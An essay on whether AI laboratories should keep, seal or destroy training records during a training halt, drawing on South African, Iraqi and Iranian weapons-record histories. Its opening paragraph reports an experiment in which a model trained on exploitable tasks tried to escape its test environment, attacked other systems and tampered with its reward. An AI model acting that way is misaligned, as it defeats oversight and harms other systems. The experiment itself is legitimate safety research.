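Anthropic later used its list of faulty tasks in an experiment, deliberately training a model on 80 that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, did not misbehave to the same degree. Researchers could hardly have run the experiment if the company had erased its records of the faulty tasks. But someone could also use the 80 tasks to train a dangerous model, which is a reason to restrict access to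 that part of the record even if a laboratory keeps the rest open.

The delay in November affected pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Anthropic put off this stage for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller research continued and would recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. They still worked for Anthropic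 and could presumably move back.

Outsiders had few ways to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still argues that the schedule did change, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. A reader who commented on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on their later training anyway, in which case the pause would have barely disrupted its work.

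### Reassurance and breakout time

A state that keeps its training records can respond quickly to a violation, although the violator will have kept its records too. Being able to respond quickly makes a halt less frightening to join, and it may discourage cheating if a violator expects others to catch up. Kennedy's safeguards rested on similar reasoning, as does Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal from an AI agreement.

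Suppose that two states each need a time T to train a prohibited model, and that one decides to cheat. The other finds out after a delay d and starts training at once. The violator finishes at T and the other state at d + T, so the violator leads by d, whatever T is. The time left to stop the violator after discovery is T − d. If both states are equally prepared, being more prepared shortens T, which leaves the violator's lead unchanged but reduces the time for diplomacy, inspection or sabotage.

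The result changes if only one state has kept its record. In an invented example, training the model takes four months with the record and six without it, and discovering the violation takes one month.

| What the two states did | Violator's lead | Time left after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept their records | 1 month | 3 months |
| Both destroyed them | 1 month | 5 months |
| Only the violator kept a copy | 3 months | 3 months |

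Destroying the records adds two months to the time needed to restart if every state complies. If one state hides a copy, its lead grows by those two months. The choice therefore depends on how likely a hidden copy is and how much harm the longer lead would do. Sealing the records instead shortens d, but only if the violator has no secret copy.

Even a short lead may matter a lot in AI. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A quick restart would ease that fear, but not his other objection, that a halt would give up AI's benefits.

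ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If these figures are right, American laboratories that could resume within weeks would risk little by stopping, because a Chinese violator would first have to close the gap with fewer new American models to learn from. The Chinese government might see this as a halt that the United States could end whenever it chose while still ahead. It would then have reason to ask the United States to put its training records in escrow, which the United States would have reason to refuse unless China did the same.

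Each side would also have to trust what the other said about its readiness. In October 2026 the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported security flaws they had found at OpenAI earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A seal on the training code could have given outsiders at least one independent sign of when large-scale work restarted, but both companies were still using some of that code for the smaller runs they had allowed to continue.

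## South Africa: nuclear files destroyed, chemical and biological files locked away

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. Its government shredded most of the technical files, apparently before any foreign inspector could ask for them, whereas the American weapons laboratories saved and studied their old test data. The South African armed forces reportedly copied the technical files of Project Coast, their secret chemical and biological weapons programme, to discs and locked the discs away under shared keys. They were then supposed to destroy the paper files.

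### From the order to the announcement

By 1989 the state arms company Armscor had built six nuclear devices and part of a seventh. They had a simple gun-type design, in which a propellant fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another. HEU contains a far larger share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) made the HEU at a pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria.

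F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, shortly after a ceasefire in the war in Angola. He wanted South Africa to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Most of the dates below come from Stumpf (1995). Stumpf headed the AEC and chaired the committee in charge of the dismantling. The Wilson Center's online archive has a copy of de Klerk's signed order, *Republic of South Africa, 'Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons'* (1990).

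| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves the dismantling in principle |
| 1 February 1990 | The pilot enrichment plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk signs the order |
| July 1990 | Engineers start taking the first device apart |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last HEU from the devices returns to the AEC overnight |
| 16 September 1991 | South Africa signs an inspection agreement |
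| 30 October 1991 | South Africa declares its nuclear materials and facilities |
| November 1991 | The first inspectors arrive to check the declaration |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells Parliament about the weapons |

The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. One of them, the American weapons engineer Kelley, gives a different order of events, however. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), he writes that engineers removed the uranium in 1991 but kept the rest of the weapons intact as a hedge until 1993, when they broke them up. If so, South Africa was a party to the treaty for nearly two years while it still had bombs that were complete except for their uranium. But Kelley's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) puts the dismantling of all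 seven devices before the end of 1991, which fits Stumpf's account better.

The engineers who had built the devices also destroyed the records, thousands of pages ranging from technical drawings to government policy. South African History Online estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents. The engineers had finished by 26 March 1993, when *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'* (Carlin, 1993) reported official confirmation that all the relevant documentation had been shredded.

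In fact some of it had survived. Circle, the Armscor factory where most of the devices were built, kept a complete set of manufacturing documents for each one, recording its dates of manufacture, any departures from the specifications, its maintenance and its destruction. Kelley explains that South Africa kept these so that outsiders would have tangible evidence of what it had dismantled. Staff also rewrote some technical documents without the secret parts, to preserve knowledge with commercial uses. A sales brochure included a drawing from the work on a more advanced bomb, without revealing what it showed, as an example of what one of the factory's milling machines could do.

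Accounts differ on whether anyone independent watched the shredding. De Klerk appointed an independent auditor, the physicist Wynand Mouton, who reported directly to him. Stumpf says that Mouton audited the entire process. A South African government document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive describes a narrower job, which was to oversee the dismantling of the six devices and make sure that all the uranium, including that of the unfinished seventh, went from Armscor to the AEC. Kelley thinks Mouton did this well but did little beyond it, and says he did not oversee the destruction of the physics and engineering papers. Many of the files were therefore probably destroyed without an independent witness, although the uranium transfer had one.

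No outsider could have witnessed the destruction without learning about the bombs. De Klerk's government had decided in 1989 to announce nothing until South Africa had joined the NPT, and it classified the dismantling as top secret. Stumpf points out that the treaty applies only from the date a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme it had already ended. The need to keep weapon designs secret was another obstacle, because the IAEA may not share them and most of its staff could not lawfully have read the drawings.

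The destruction also had a less respectable motive. South African History Online reports that people later explained it as a way to stop any successor government from rebuilding the technology. Apartheid was ending, and the African National Congress (ANC) was likely to win the first democratic election. Other parts of the state were destroying sensitive records at the same time, and Harris, in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, has no doubt that the nuclear papers were part of this wider purge.

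### How the inspectors tested the claim

The first IAEA team arrived in November 1991 to check whether South Africa had declared all its nuclear materials and facilities. The declaration included hundreds of kilograms of HEU. Outsiders correctly guessed that it came from a weapons programme, but South Africa was not obliged to explain it. Inspectors audited the uranium for sixteen months before South Africa admitted to the programme.

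An enrichment plant sorts uranium-235 without creating or destroying it, so the amounts going in and coming out have to match. In simplified form:

F × f = P × p + T × t + L

F is the mass of uranium that operators fed in, P is the enriched product and T is the depleted uranium left over, called tails. The lowercase letters give the share of uranium-235 in each, and L is the uranium-235 that escaped as gas or stayed in the machinery. Inspectors who know everything except P can calculate how much HEU the plant must have made and compare that with the state's declaration.

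The tails caused the most trouble. Stumpf reports that more than 270 cylinders of tails held far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. Because tails had little value, nobody had mixed the contents evenly or measured them accurately enough for inspectors. Even a tiny error in measuring them could make the overall count unreliable. If a hypothetical plant had 400 tonnes of tails and inspectors knew the uranium-235 share only to within 0.01 percentage points, 40 kilograms of uranium-235 would be in doubt. The IAEA estimates that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in the form of HEU could be enough for a bomb.

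The plant's operating records helped narrow this down. In August 1979 the uranium gas reacted with the hydrogen that carried it through the machines, and the plant stopped until the following April. The operators withdrew no more HEU until July 1981. From June to December 1986 they used the plant to make low-enriched fuel for a power station. Those gaps limited how much HEU South Africa could have made. The inspectors spent 21 months comparing the records with the declared output. If the engineers had shredded the operating logs along with the bomb drawings, the inspectors would have had to rely much more on the cylinders.

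They also looked at the plant itself. The IAEA reported in 1992 that South Africa had dismantled and removed the separation units from the stages that made HEU. South Africa was already preparing the empty space for a different, commercial enrichment project.

After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA also had to check what was left of the weapons. Teams of about twelve made three main visits between April and August 1993. Most members continued with the uranium accounts, while the others mapped the weapons programme and checked whether it was consistent with those accounts. They could use the surviving build histories for this, since each device they recorded should correspond to a quantity of uranium back in the AEC's store. Kelley explains why the factory had kept these histories, drawing partly on the IAEA's own account of the visits, *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon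 and Perricos, 1995).

Kelley was the only IAEA employee cleared to see weapon designs, so he conducted every interview that touched on them, with help from a Russian contractor during the June visit. He then gave the IAEA's director general a statement of his findings without the design details. His investigation of the weapons took only about 30 person-days in the field.

The inspectors also asked to see other military and industrial sites, and South Africa agreed each time. At Potchefstroom they found a small bunker for testing explosives that few people outside the programme had known about. They took away a metal fragment, and a laboratory found traces of HEU on it, which nobody had expected at a site for non-nuclear tests. When the inspectors questioned them without revealing this result, the South Africans explained that workers had machined the test parts on the same lathes as the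 HEU, which accounted for the contamination. The fragment let the inspectors test South Africa's account without relying on documents.

In September 1993 the IAEA's member states accepted that South Africa's declaration of its nuclear material was complete and that it had destroyed its weapons hardware. The IAEA had also supervised the destruction of the country's two underground test shafts. Iraq, which had destroyed weapons without keeping proof, was still under inspection at the time.

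### Doubts about uranium and doubts about paper

Heinonen (2014), in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, notes that the IAEA was still checking South Africa's production of low-enriched uranium after the verdict of September 1993. In 2010 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use, though measuring some drums of mixed waste took until 2012. Over nearly two decades, further measurement steadily reduced the doubts about the uranium.

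Nobody could reduce the doubts about the paper records in the same way. Harris, writing about the programme's secrecy, says there is evidence that some of the relevant documents survived. According to a contemporary summary, *South Africa* (2023), the government told inspectors that it had destroyed all the programme's components, "including drawings and computer software". But Kelley says the engineers in charge, being mechanical engineers, concentrated on the hardware and paid little or no attention to computers and computer codes. They also spent little time on the records at the AEC, which Armscor did not control. Both statements can be true only if somebody else dealt with the software. A laboratory asked to destroy its training record could make the same mistake by collecting the notebooks and forgetting a server.

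The expertise also survived. More than 1,000 people had worked on the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. Kelley thinks Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town, was better placed to start a new programme than the main bomb factories were, because it still had the test facilities, computer codes and experienced staff. He also suspects that work at Circle on magnets suited to uranium centrifuges may have benefited the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, at a time when South African engineers were looking for jobs.

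Inspectors could not ask about foreign suppliers. South Africa had insisted on this because the programme had broken international sanctions, and the answers might have exposed people and companies to prosecution. De Klerk had told Parliament that the country had built its bombs without foreign help. The Mail & Guardian's *FW de Klerk's three lies* (1994) contradicted him with transcripts from the secret trial of an army brigadier, which the newspaper took as proof that South Africa and Israel had worked together on nuclear weapons. The uranium balance measures only how much material a plant produced, so it could not have revealed cooperation such as training engineers.

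The state's intentions are also harder to judge without the policy files. Stumpf maintains that South Africa never meant to use the bombs in an attack. The Institute for Science and International Security quotes Roger Jardine, who coordinated science policy for the ANC and was one of many ANC members who believed the apartheid government would have dropped them on black Africans. Minutes and planning papers might have settled the disagreement.

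Kelley's first lesson from the inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible. He accepts that the IAEA reached the right answer, but it had to work from circumstantial evidence because South Africa had already dismantled the weapons.

The IAEA then lost most of its own evidence. To keep the material safe, it had held every copy of the detailed reports and photographs in Vienna and shared none with its member states. By 2004 staff could find almost nothing. Some of the files reappeared in 2008, and a clerk destroyed them the next year. If an AI agreement placed the training records needed for a lawful restart in escrow with one custodian, an office move and a careless clear-out could destroy them just as easily.

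### The discs and trunks of Project Coast

Project Coast belonged to the South African Defence Force. If its technical files did end up on locked discs, the plan amounted to sealing one copy and destroying the others. Opening the discs would have taken several people, so no single official could quietly sell the contents or hand them to a foreign government. But the plan also depended on destroying every paper copy, since the locks would have protected only what was on the discs.

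The order to destroy paper came while security officials feared losing control of their records. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, found that this fear dated from February 1990. The intelligence service began destroying its files systematically in 1991, the security police in 1992 and the Defence Force in 1993.

From November 1992, Defence Force units could destroy records only with the express approval of Lieutenant-General Steyn, who was investigating the force's intelligence work. In June 1993 the cabinet approved guidelines for destroying "state sensitive" records throughout the government. The head of the Defence Force ordered units to apply them at once, which in effect cancelled Steyn's control, according to the commission's account of the military records. Teams from the inspector general's office and counter-intelligence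 then visited the units and selected files for destruction.

The purge made it easier for people to take documents home, because everyone could assume that a missing file had been shredded. The commission's chronology describes the official programmes as cover for widespread removals and destruction by individuals. Some operatives apparently kept records as "insurance policies" in case a new government came after them.

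In 1997 the National Intelligence Agency came across several trunks of classified documents on the chemical and biological weapons programme. Investigators linked the trunks to Wouter Basson, the army doctor who had run Project Coast. They had survived for about four years after the purge, and no audit of the discs could have revealed them, even if an inspector had found the safe locked and every key in the right hands.

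The two programmes also differed in what inspectors could measure. The IAEA could measure South Africa's uranium even when it doubted the paperwork, but inspectors have less to measure with chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory can regrow a bacterial culture from a single vial, so the amount it has destroyed is a poor guide to how much it could make later. Training records are much more like cultures than uranium in this respect, because a single surviving copy is enough to make more.

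### Balancing the books on an AI programme

Inspectors of an AI halt could calculate a balance for computing time, similar to the one for uranium. They would estimate how many chip-hours a laboratory's machines could have supplied before the halt, then subtract the hours recorded in its logs. Suppose the machines could have supplied 10 million hours on H100 chips and the logs cover 9.2 million, including idle time. The missing 800,000 hours would be enough for two runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since one such run takes just under 300,000 hours by the draft's figures. The laboratory might have an innocent explanation, but inspectors would know to ask for it.

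Records of computing use would be less reliable than South Africa's uranium records, because an inspector can still measure uranium-235 in its cylinder twenty years later, while computing leaves little evidence apart from the logs and perhaps an electricity bill. If a laboratory destroyed its experiment logs on the first day of the halt, inspectors would lose the best evidence of how many large models it had already trained, including any it hadn't declared.

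Inspectors can't check training records with this kind of material balance, because copying a runbook leaves no shortfall for them to find. South Africa could show that little or no HEU was unaccounted for, but it could not have shown that no copies of its drawings survived, even if Mouton had shredded every original himself.

South Africa could accept that because a drawing of a gun-type bomb is of little use without the uranium. The design was so simple that engineers could be confident it would work without a nuclear test, yet the country was allowed to keep hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium under inspection. In an AI halt, inspectors would have to track chips as they tracked the uranium. A hidden runbook would do limited harm if they could account for nearly all the large clusters, but otherwise destroying the known copies would offer little reassurance.

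South Africa's treatment of its nuclear papers suggests a way to divide a training record. It kept the build histories, which helped inspectors count the devices, and shredded most of the papers that would have helped someone design new ones. A laboratory could likewise keep a ledger of its large runs, with the dates, chips, total computation and a fingerprint of each finished model, and seal or destroy the configurations and runbooks. The division would be awkward because experiment logs contain both kinds of information. Inspectors would need to check the ledger against the full logs while both still existed. One or two vetted people could do this and report only the result, as Kelley did.

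South Africa was also unusually willing to be inspected. Its leaders had come to see the bombs as a liability and wanted the world to believe they were gone. They invited the IAEA to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", as Stumpf puts it. An AI company that expected to resume training and the government that hosted it would both be less forthcoming.

South Africa had more than three years between the decision to dismantle its nuclear weapons and the speech to Parliament to choose what inspectors would later see. AI laboratories might have as long while governments negotiated a pause. The South African cabinet did order a moratorium on destroying records, but only in November 1995, after the shredding was largely over. States could agree on a similar ban on deletion at the start of their talks and lift it once inspectors had drawn up an inventory, so that inspectors would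 at least know which files had existed.

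## Iraq and Iran: records that inspectors had to find

Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991, around the time South Africa was giving up its bombs. South Africa had kept build histories and enrichment logs that inspectors could check. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its papers along with the weapons, but it had hidden more than half a million pages, which routine inspections missed and which came to light only after a defection. Iran also secretly kept a large archive of its nuclear weapons work, and routine inspections had not found it when Israeli agents stole part of it in 2018.

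### What Iraq had to declare

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) gave Iraq 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and its nuclear weapons material. Iraq also had to declare the facilities that made them. International teams would then remove everything on the list, destroy it or supervise its destruction. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. Other states could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

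The paragraphs on declarations cover weapons, parts, materials and buildings, but do not mention documents. The Council corrected this omission that August, when it demanded access to Iraq's records and told Iraq to stop concealing or destroying anything connected with the banned programmes. Iraq carried out its secret destruction that same summer.

### Why secret destruction was so hard to check

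Iraq admitted in March 1992 that it had kept some banned weapons, and said it had since destroyed them. According to UNSCOM briefing material at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, it had kept two-thirds of its working missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraq violated the UN resolution by destroying them without the international supervision it required.

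It also spoiled the inspectors' arithmetic. They wanted to know what remained, R, from the amounts produced, used and destroyed:

R = P − U − D

In a hypothetical case, a state made between 10 and 12 tonnes of nerve agent, used none and destroyed all of it. If inspectors had watched the destruction and weighed 10 tonnes, at most 2 tonnes could be missing. If they arrived a year later and could infer only that the state had destroyed between 6 and 12 tonnes, as much as 6 tonnes could be missing. The state would look more suspicious in the second case because three times as much could be missing, even though it did the same thing in both.

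Iraq eventually acknowledged that in 1991 it had destroyed all its VX, a nerve agent, along with the main chemicals for making it, about 150 tonnes of other ingredients and the related documents. UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999, still listed VX as an open issue in 2002. UNMOVIC (2005) concluded that the secret destruction had prolonged the checks and eliminated physical evidence that inspectors needed.

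Iraq also overstated the number of missiles it had destroyed in 1991, declaring 89 when the true number was 83. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which contains UNSCOM's report on the previous six months, Iraq apparently added the extra six to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. A laboratory could similarly report that it had deleted an archive when it had moved part of it elsewhere.

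### The chicken farm

UNSCOM never believed that Iraq had destroyed all its documents. Its inspectors asked for the destruction order, or at least its date, and got neither. They thought it inconceivable that a government would erase every trace of research that had cost billions of dollars.

Even so, in June 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had done most of what the resolution required on missiles and chemical weapons. Its main remaining concern was biological weapons. In early August Iraq threatened to end all cooperation unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for years, left Baghdad for Jordan. Within a week the Iraqi government had dropped its deadline, blamed Kamel for hiding information and invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to come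 back.

On 20 August, at the end of that visit, Ekéus complained publicly that he still hadn't received a single document. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested that they stop at a farm that had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes, photographs and some weapon parts. The boxes held well over half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme but many about chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles.

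Iraqi officials then explained how the papers had survived. In the summer of 1991, a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents, which the directors took to mean documents on production technology. Security officers collected the boxes and left no receipts. Iraq had therefore given up many finished weapons while protecting the instructions for making more. A government preparing for an AI halt might likewise let inspectors count its models and chips while hiding the training code.

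UNSCOM noticed that the boxes held no papers from the headquarters of Iraq's military industry or from the defence ministry, and too few on production and foreign suppliers. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Documents*, a set of UNSCOM slides, includes an overhead image of the farm on 26 July that shows about ten shipping containers between two sheds. A second image, from 9 August, after Kamel had left, shows the containers gone and lorries coming and going. Iraq said the containers had carried the potato harvest, but images from other years show no such containers. Officials had at least eleven days between the second image and Ekéus's visit to remove whatever they most wanted to keep.

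UNSCOM had to revise much of what it thought it knew. Iraq had already admitted during Ekéus's visit that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraqi officials also admitted to a much larger VX programme when inspectors confronted them with evidence from the farm. In late September they disclosed designs for missiles that could fly up to 3,000 kilometres, and work on a missile to carry a nuclear device. UNSCOM (1999) acknowledged that it had mostly taken Iraq's declarations at face value when making its earlier favourable findings. After 1995 its inspectors insisted on documents or physical evidence, and they investigated Iraq's methods of concealment as well as what it had hidden.

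The papers also mattered for future monitoring, because UNSCOM planned to concentrate inside Iraq on technologies Iraq had already mastered and to watch imports for the ones it had not. Inspectors could use an AI laboratory's training record the same way. If its postmortems showed that it could train reliably on 50,000 chips but had never solved a problem with a newer kind of chip, inspectors would know which clusters to watch closely and which purchases or hires to ask about. This strengthens Scher's case for keeping old records as a baseline.

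UNSCOM was much better at monitoring machines than at tracking records. In mid-1995 its cameras showed Iraqi staff still using missile equipment that UNSCOM had marked for destruction, and its chemical monitors found that someone had moved and used four tagged items without permission. But UNSCOM couldn't tag the boxes of paper because it didn't know where they were.

### Iraq's failure to prove that it had disarmed

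After 1995, Iraq struggled to convince anyone even when it told the truth. Kamel told Ekéus in Jordan that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, according to a transcript made public in 2003. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days. People who inform on hidden AI records would need better protection than he had.

After Butler succeeded Ekéus as chairman, *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998) still had separate sections on Iraq's unilateral destruction, its documents and its concealment. When inspections resumed in November 2002 after a four-year gap, UNMOVIC used UNSCOM's reports and the old Iraqi declarations in its own archive to list the open questions. UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) explains that Iraq lacked documents or other evidence for its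 claim to have destroyed its biological weapons.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Their search teams found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles, and in 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. The missing paperwork was only one cause of the doubts about whether Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, and Saddam Hussein apparently wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons.

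UNSCOM had asked for the orders to destroy the weapons and for field reports on how soldiers had carried out those orders. These documents would have helped, although after the affair of the 89 missiles, inspectors would have suspected forgery.

Inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere at any time because the country had lost a war. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that such powers are unlikely to serve as a model for future inspections. Even with them, inspectors took four years to find half a million pages, so inspectors with weaker powers shouldn't expect to find a hidden drive of training records.

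### The inspectors' own archive

The Security Council closed UNMOVIC on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining. Resolution 1762 asked the Secretary-General to keep the sensitive information in UNMOVIC's files under strict control (United Nations, 2007). This made the UN the long-term custodian of an archive on how to make weapons of mass destruction, a useful precedent for holding AI training records in escrow.

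The *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, lists papers, videotapes, photographs, CDs, equipment and chemical agents in UNMOVIC's archive. It also mentions that the Council might consider destroying part of the archive. Ewen Buchanan, UNMOVIC's spokesman, told Arms Control Today that most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive information. Archivists therefore couldn't simply remove the sensitive pages and open the rest.

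UNMOVIC classified its files to protect technical information that could help someone develop weapons and to keep the names of people, countries, banks and foreign companies confidential, according to the record of the UN Security Council (2007) meeting that closed the commission. An AI archive would need both protections, because training records contain methods as well as trade secrets and engineers' names.

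The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007) set how long the sensitive files would stay closed. UN Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the usual closure period for other UN records.

| Type of file | Closed for | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UN records | Usually 20 years | Researchers can see them |
| UNMOVIC files marked confidential | 30 years | Review every five years |
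| UNMOVIC files marked strictly confidential | 60 years | Review every five years |

When the closure period ends, the Secretary-General reviews the UNMOVIC files, consults any state that supplied information in confidence, and may then recommend releasing them. The recommendation passes if no member of the Security Council objects, so any one of its fifteen members could presumably keep a file closed for ever.

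Governments and bodies such as the IAEA can apply for earlier access. A committee of three, whom the Secretary-General nominates and the Council approves, considers the reasons and makes a recommendation, which goes back to the Council for objections. This strict release rule is sensible for files that nobody should need in a hurry, but it would suit an AI halt less well. A laboratory with permission to restart might meet every condition in the agreement and still be unable to get its runbooks because one government objected.

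The letter also omits the start date for the 30- and 60-year periods. If they run from the date of the letter, the first reviews are due in 2037, but if they run from the creation of each document, a confidential file from 1991 was due for review in 2021. An AI agreement should specify the start date, since a sixteen-year difference could exceed the length of the halt.

Iraq was to receive UNMOVIC's harmless property, but the letter gives it no right to the weapons files. The archive was never meant to help the original owner resume work. An escrow for AI records would need to return them intact and in a form that a laboratory could still run, which is much harder for an archivist than keeping them sealed.

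UNMOVIC shared some of what it had learned without opening the files. It sent the Council a *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* in 2006 and published the longer history in June 2007. It removed or generalised the technical details in the published version, and most of the underlying documents, including those from the farm, stayed private. Custodians of training records could publish lessons about dangerous failures in the same way, though the lessons might be of little use to engineers without the technical details.

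Looking after the archive was not straightforward. In August 2007, staff packing up UNMOVIC's New York offices found small containers that an inventory listed as phosgene, a choking gas. Tests showed that they held a harmless solvent, which meant the inspectors had been wrong about what was in their own office. The Council then asked for a briefing on better physical security. The UN held back $12 million of Iraqi oil money for the remaining costs, including archiving and disposal.

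Records kept for a long time also need care after the people who arranged their custody have gone. The UN staff handbook still lists the bulletin on UNMOVIC's records (United Nations, 2009) as active. In June 2026 the UN Archives closed its New York reading room to prepare for a move, and the room will not reopen before 2028. If the UNMOVIC files have to move too, somebody will need to check every box, given what happened to the IAEA's South African files.

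The UN had been careful with material on nuclear bomb design for years, but it could restrict access only to its own copies. In March 2006 the American government began putting captured Iraqi documents on a public website. It shut the site down that November, after weapons experts complained that some of the papers explained parts of the design of a nuclear bomb.

### The Iranian archive

In the late 1990s senior Iranian officials decided to build nuclear weapons and test one underground. In late 2003 the government stopped most of the programme, which it called Project AMAD, but kept the files. On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in a suburb of Tehran and took many of the files, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iran Nuclear Archive* (2019). The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the theft on 30 April.

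The agents took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs, including photographs and videos. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that Israeli officials estimate this was a fifth of the archive. The officials also said that Iran had gathered the papers from scattered sites after it signed a nuclear agreement with six world powers in 2015, and had put them in safes in an ordinary-looking warehouse, without the heavy guard that might have attracted attention. This account comes from the people who stole the papers, and nobody independent has confirmed all of it.

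Some of Arnold, Bunn and their colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center went to Tel Aviv in January 2019 at Israel's invitation. They had one full day of briefings and saw samples from the archive that their hosts had chosen. Bunn and a colleague told the Nuclear Threat Initiative about these limits, and said the Israelis believed they had taken a representative part of the archive.

The Harvard team, Arnold and colleagues, concluded that Iran had made more technical progress than outsiders had understood, with help from foreign scientists and access to several foreign weapon designs. They found that Project AMAD had an approved budget and a plan for five weapons and an underground test. At least one document indicated that a committee including President Mohammad Khatami had approved the decision to build the weapons. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *The Iranian Nuclear Archive*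 (2019) reached a similar view of the programme's scale in the early 2000s. The foundation campaigned against the 2015 agreement, so its support counts for less than that of the former American energy secretary Ernest Moniz, who had helped negotiate it. In the Belfer Center's *Commentary on "The Iran Nuclear Archive"*, he and Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall called the Harvard report a valuable check on Netanyahu's claims.

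The IAEA had investigated the same history without the archive. It concluded in December 2015 that Iran made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and did some work after that. It thought the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, and it found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Its governing board then closed the matter. The archive made the programme look more serious, because it contained an approved plan for five bombs, which is hard to describe as a feasibility study. It didn't show that Iran had carried on in secret after 2009.

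Iran dismissed the archive as a forgery. Its foreign minister called the announcement a rehash of old allegations, and a spokesman at its UN mission ridiculed the idea that Iran would leave sensitive information in a random warehouse in Tehran. That claim of forgery has become hard to defend. American and European officials judged the papers genuine, and the IAEA used information from Israel to ask about places that Iran had never declared. When Iran let inspectors into two of them in 2020, after months of refusal, they found particles of processed uranium, which forged documents would not explain. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

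### Intent or ordinary record-keeping?

Netanyahu argued that Iran would not have hidden and catalogued its files so carefully unless it meant to use them again. The concealment supports him to some extent, because Iran had promised in 2015 never to seek nuclear weapons, and a government that had abandoned the idea for good would have had little practical need for bomb designs.

But governments rarely throw away expensive research, and the American laboratories scanned their own test records without any order to resume testing. Iran also had a reason to hide the papers whatever its future plans, because they would have shown that it had lied to the IAEA about the past. American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its leader had not revived the programme suspended in 2003. Tobey and Bunn (2019), in *Iran's Secret Nuclear Documents*,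 thought that the archive left open what plan, if any, Iran had had for nuclear weapons since 2003.

Iran may have kept the files because it was undecided and wanted to be able to decide later. An AI laboratory that hid its runbooks during a halt might be equally undecided. Inspectors could argue about its motives for years, so an agreement would do better to set a rule on possession that applies regardless of motive.

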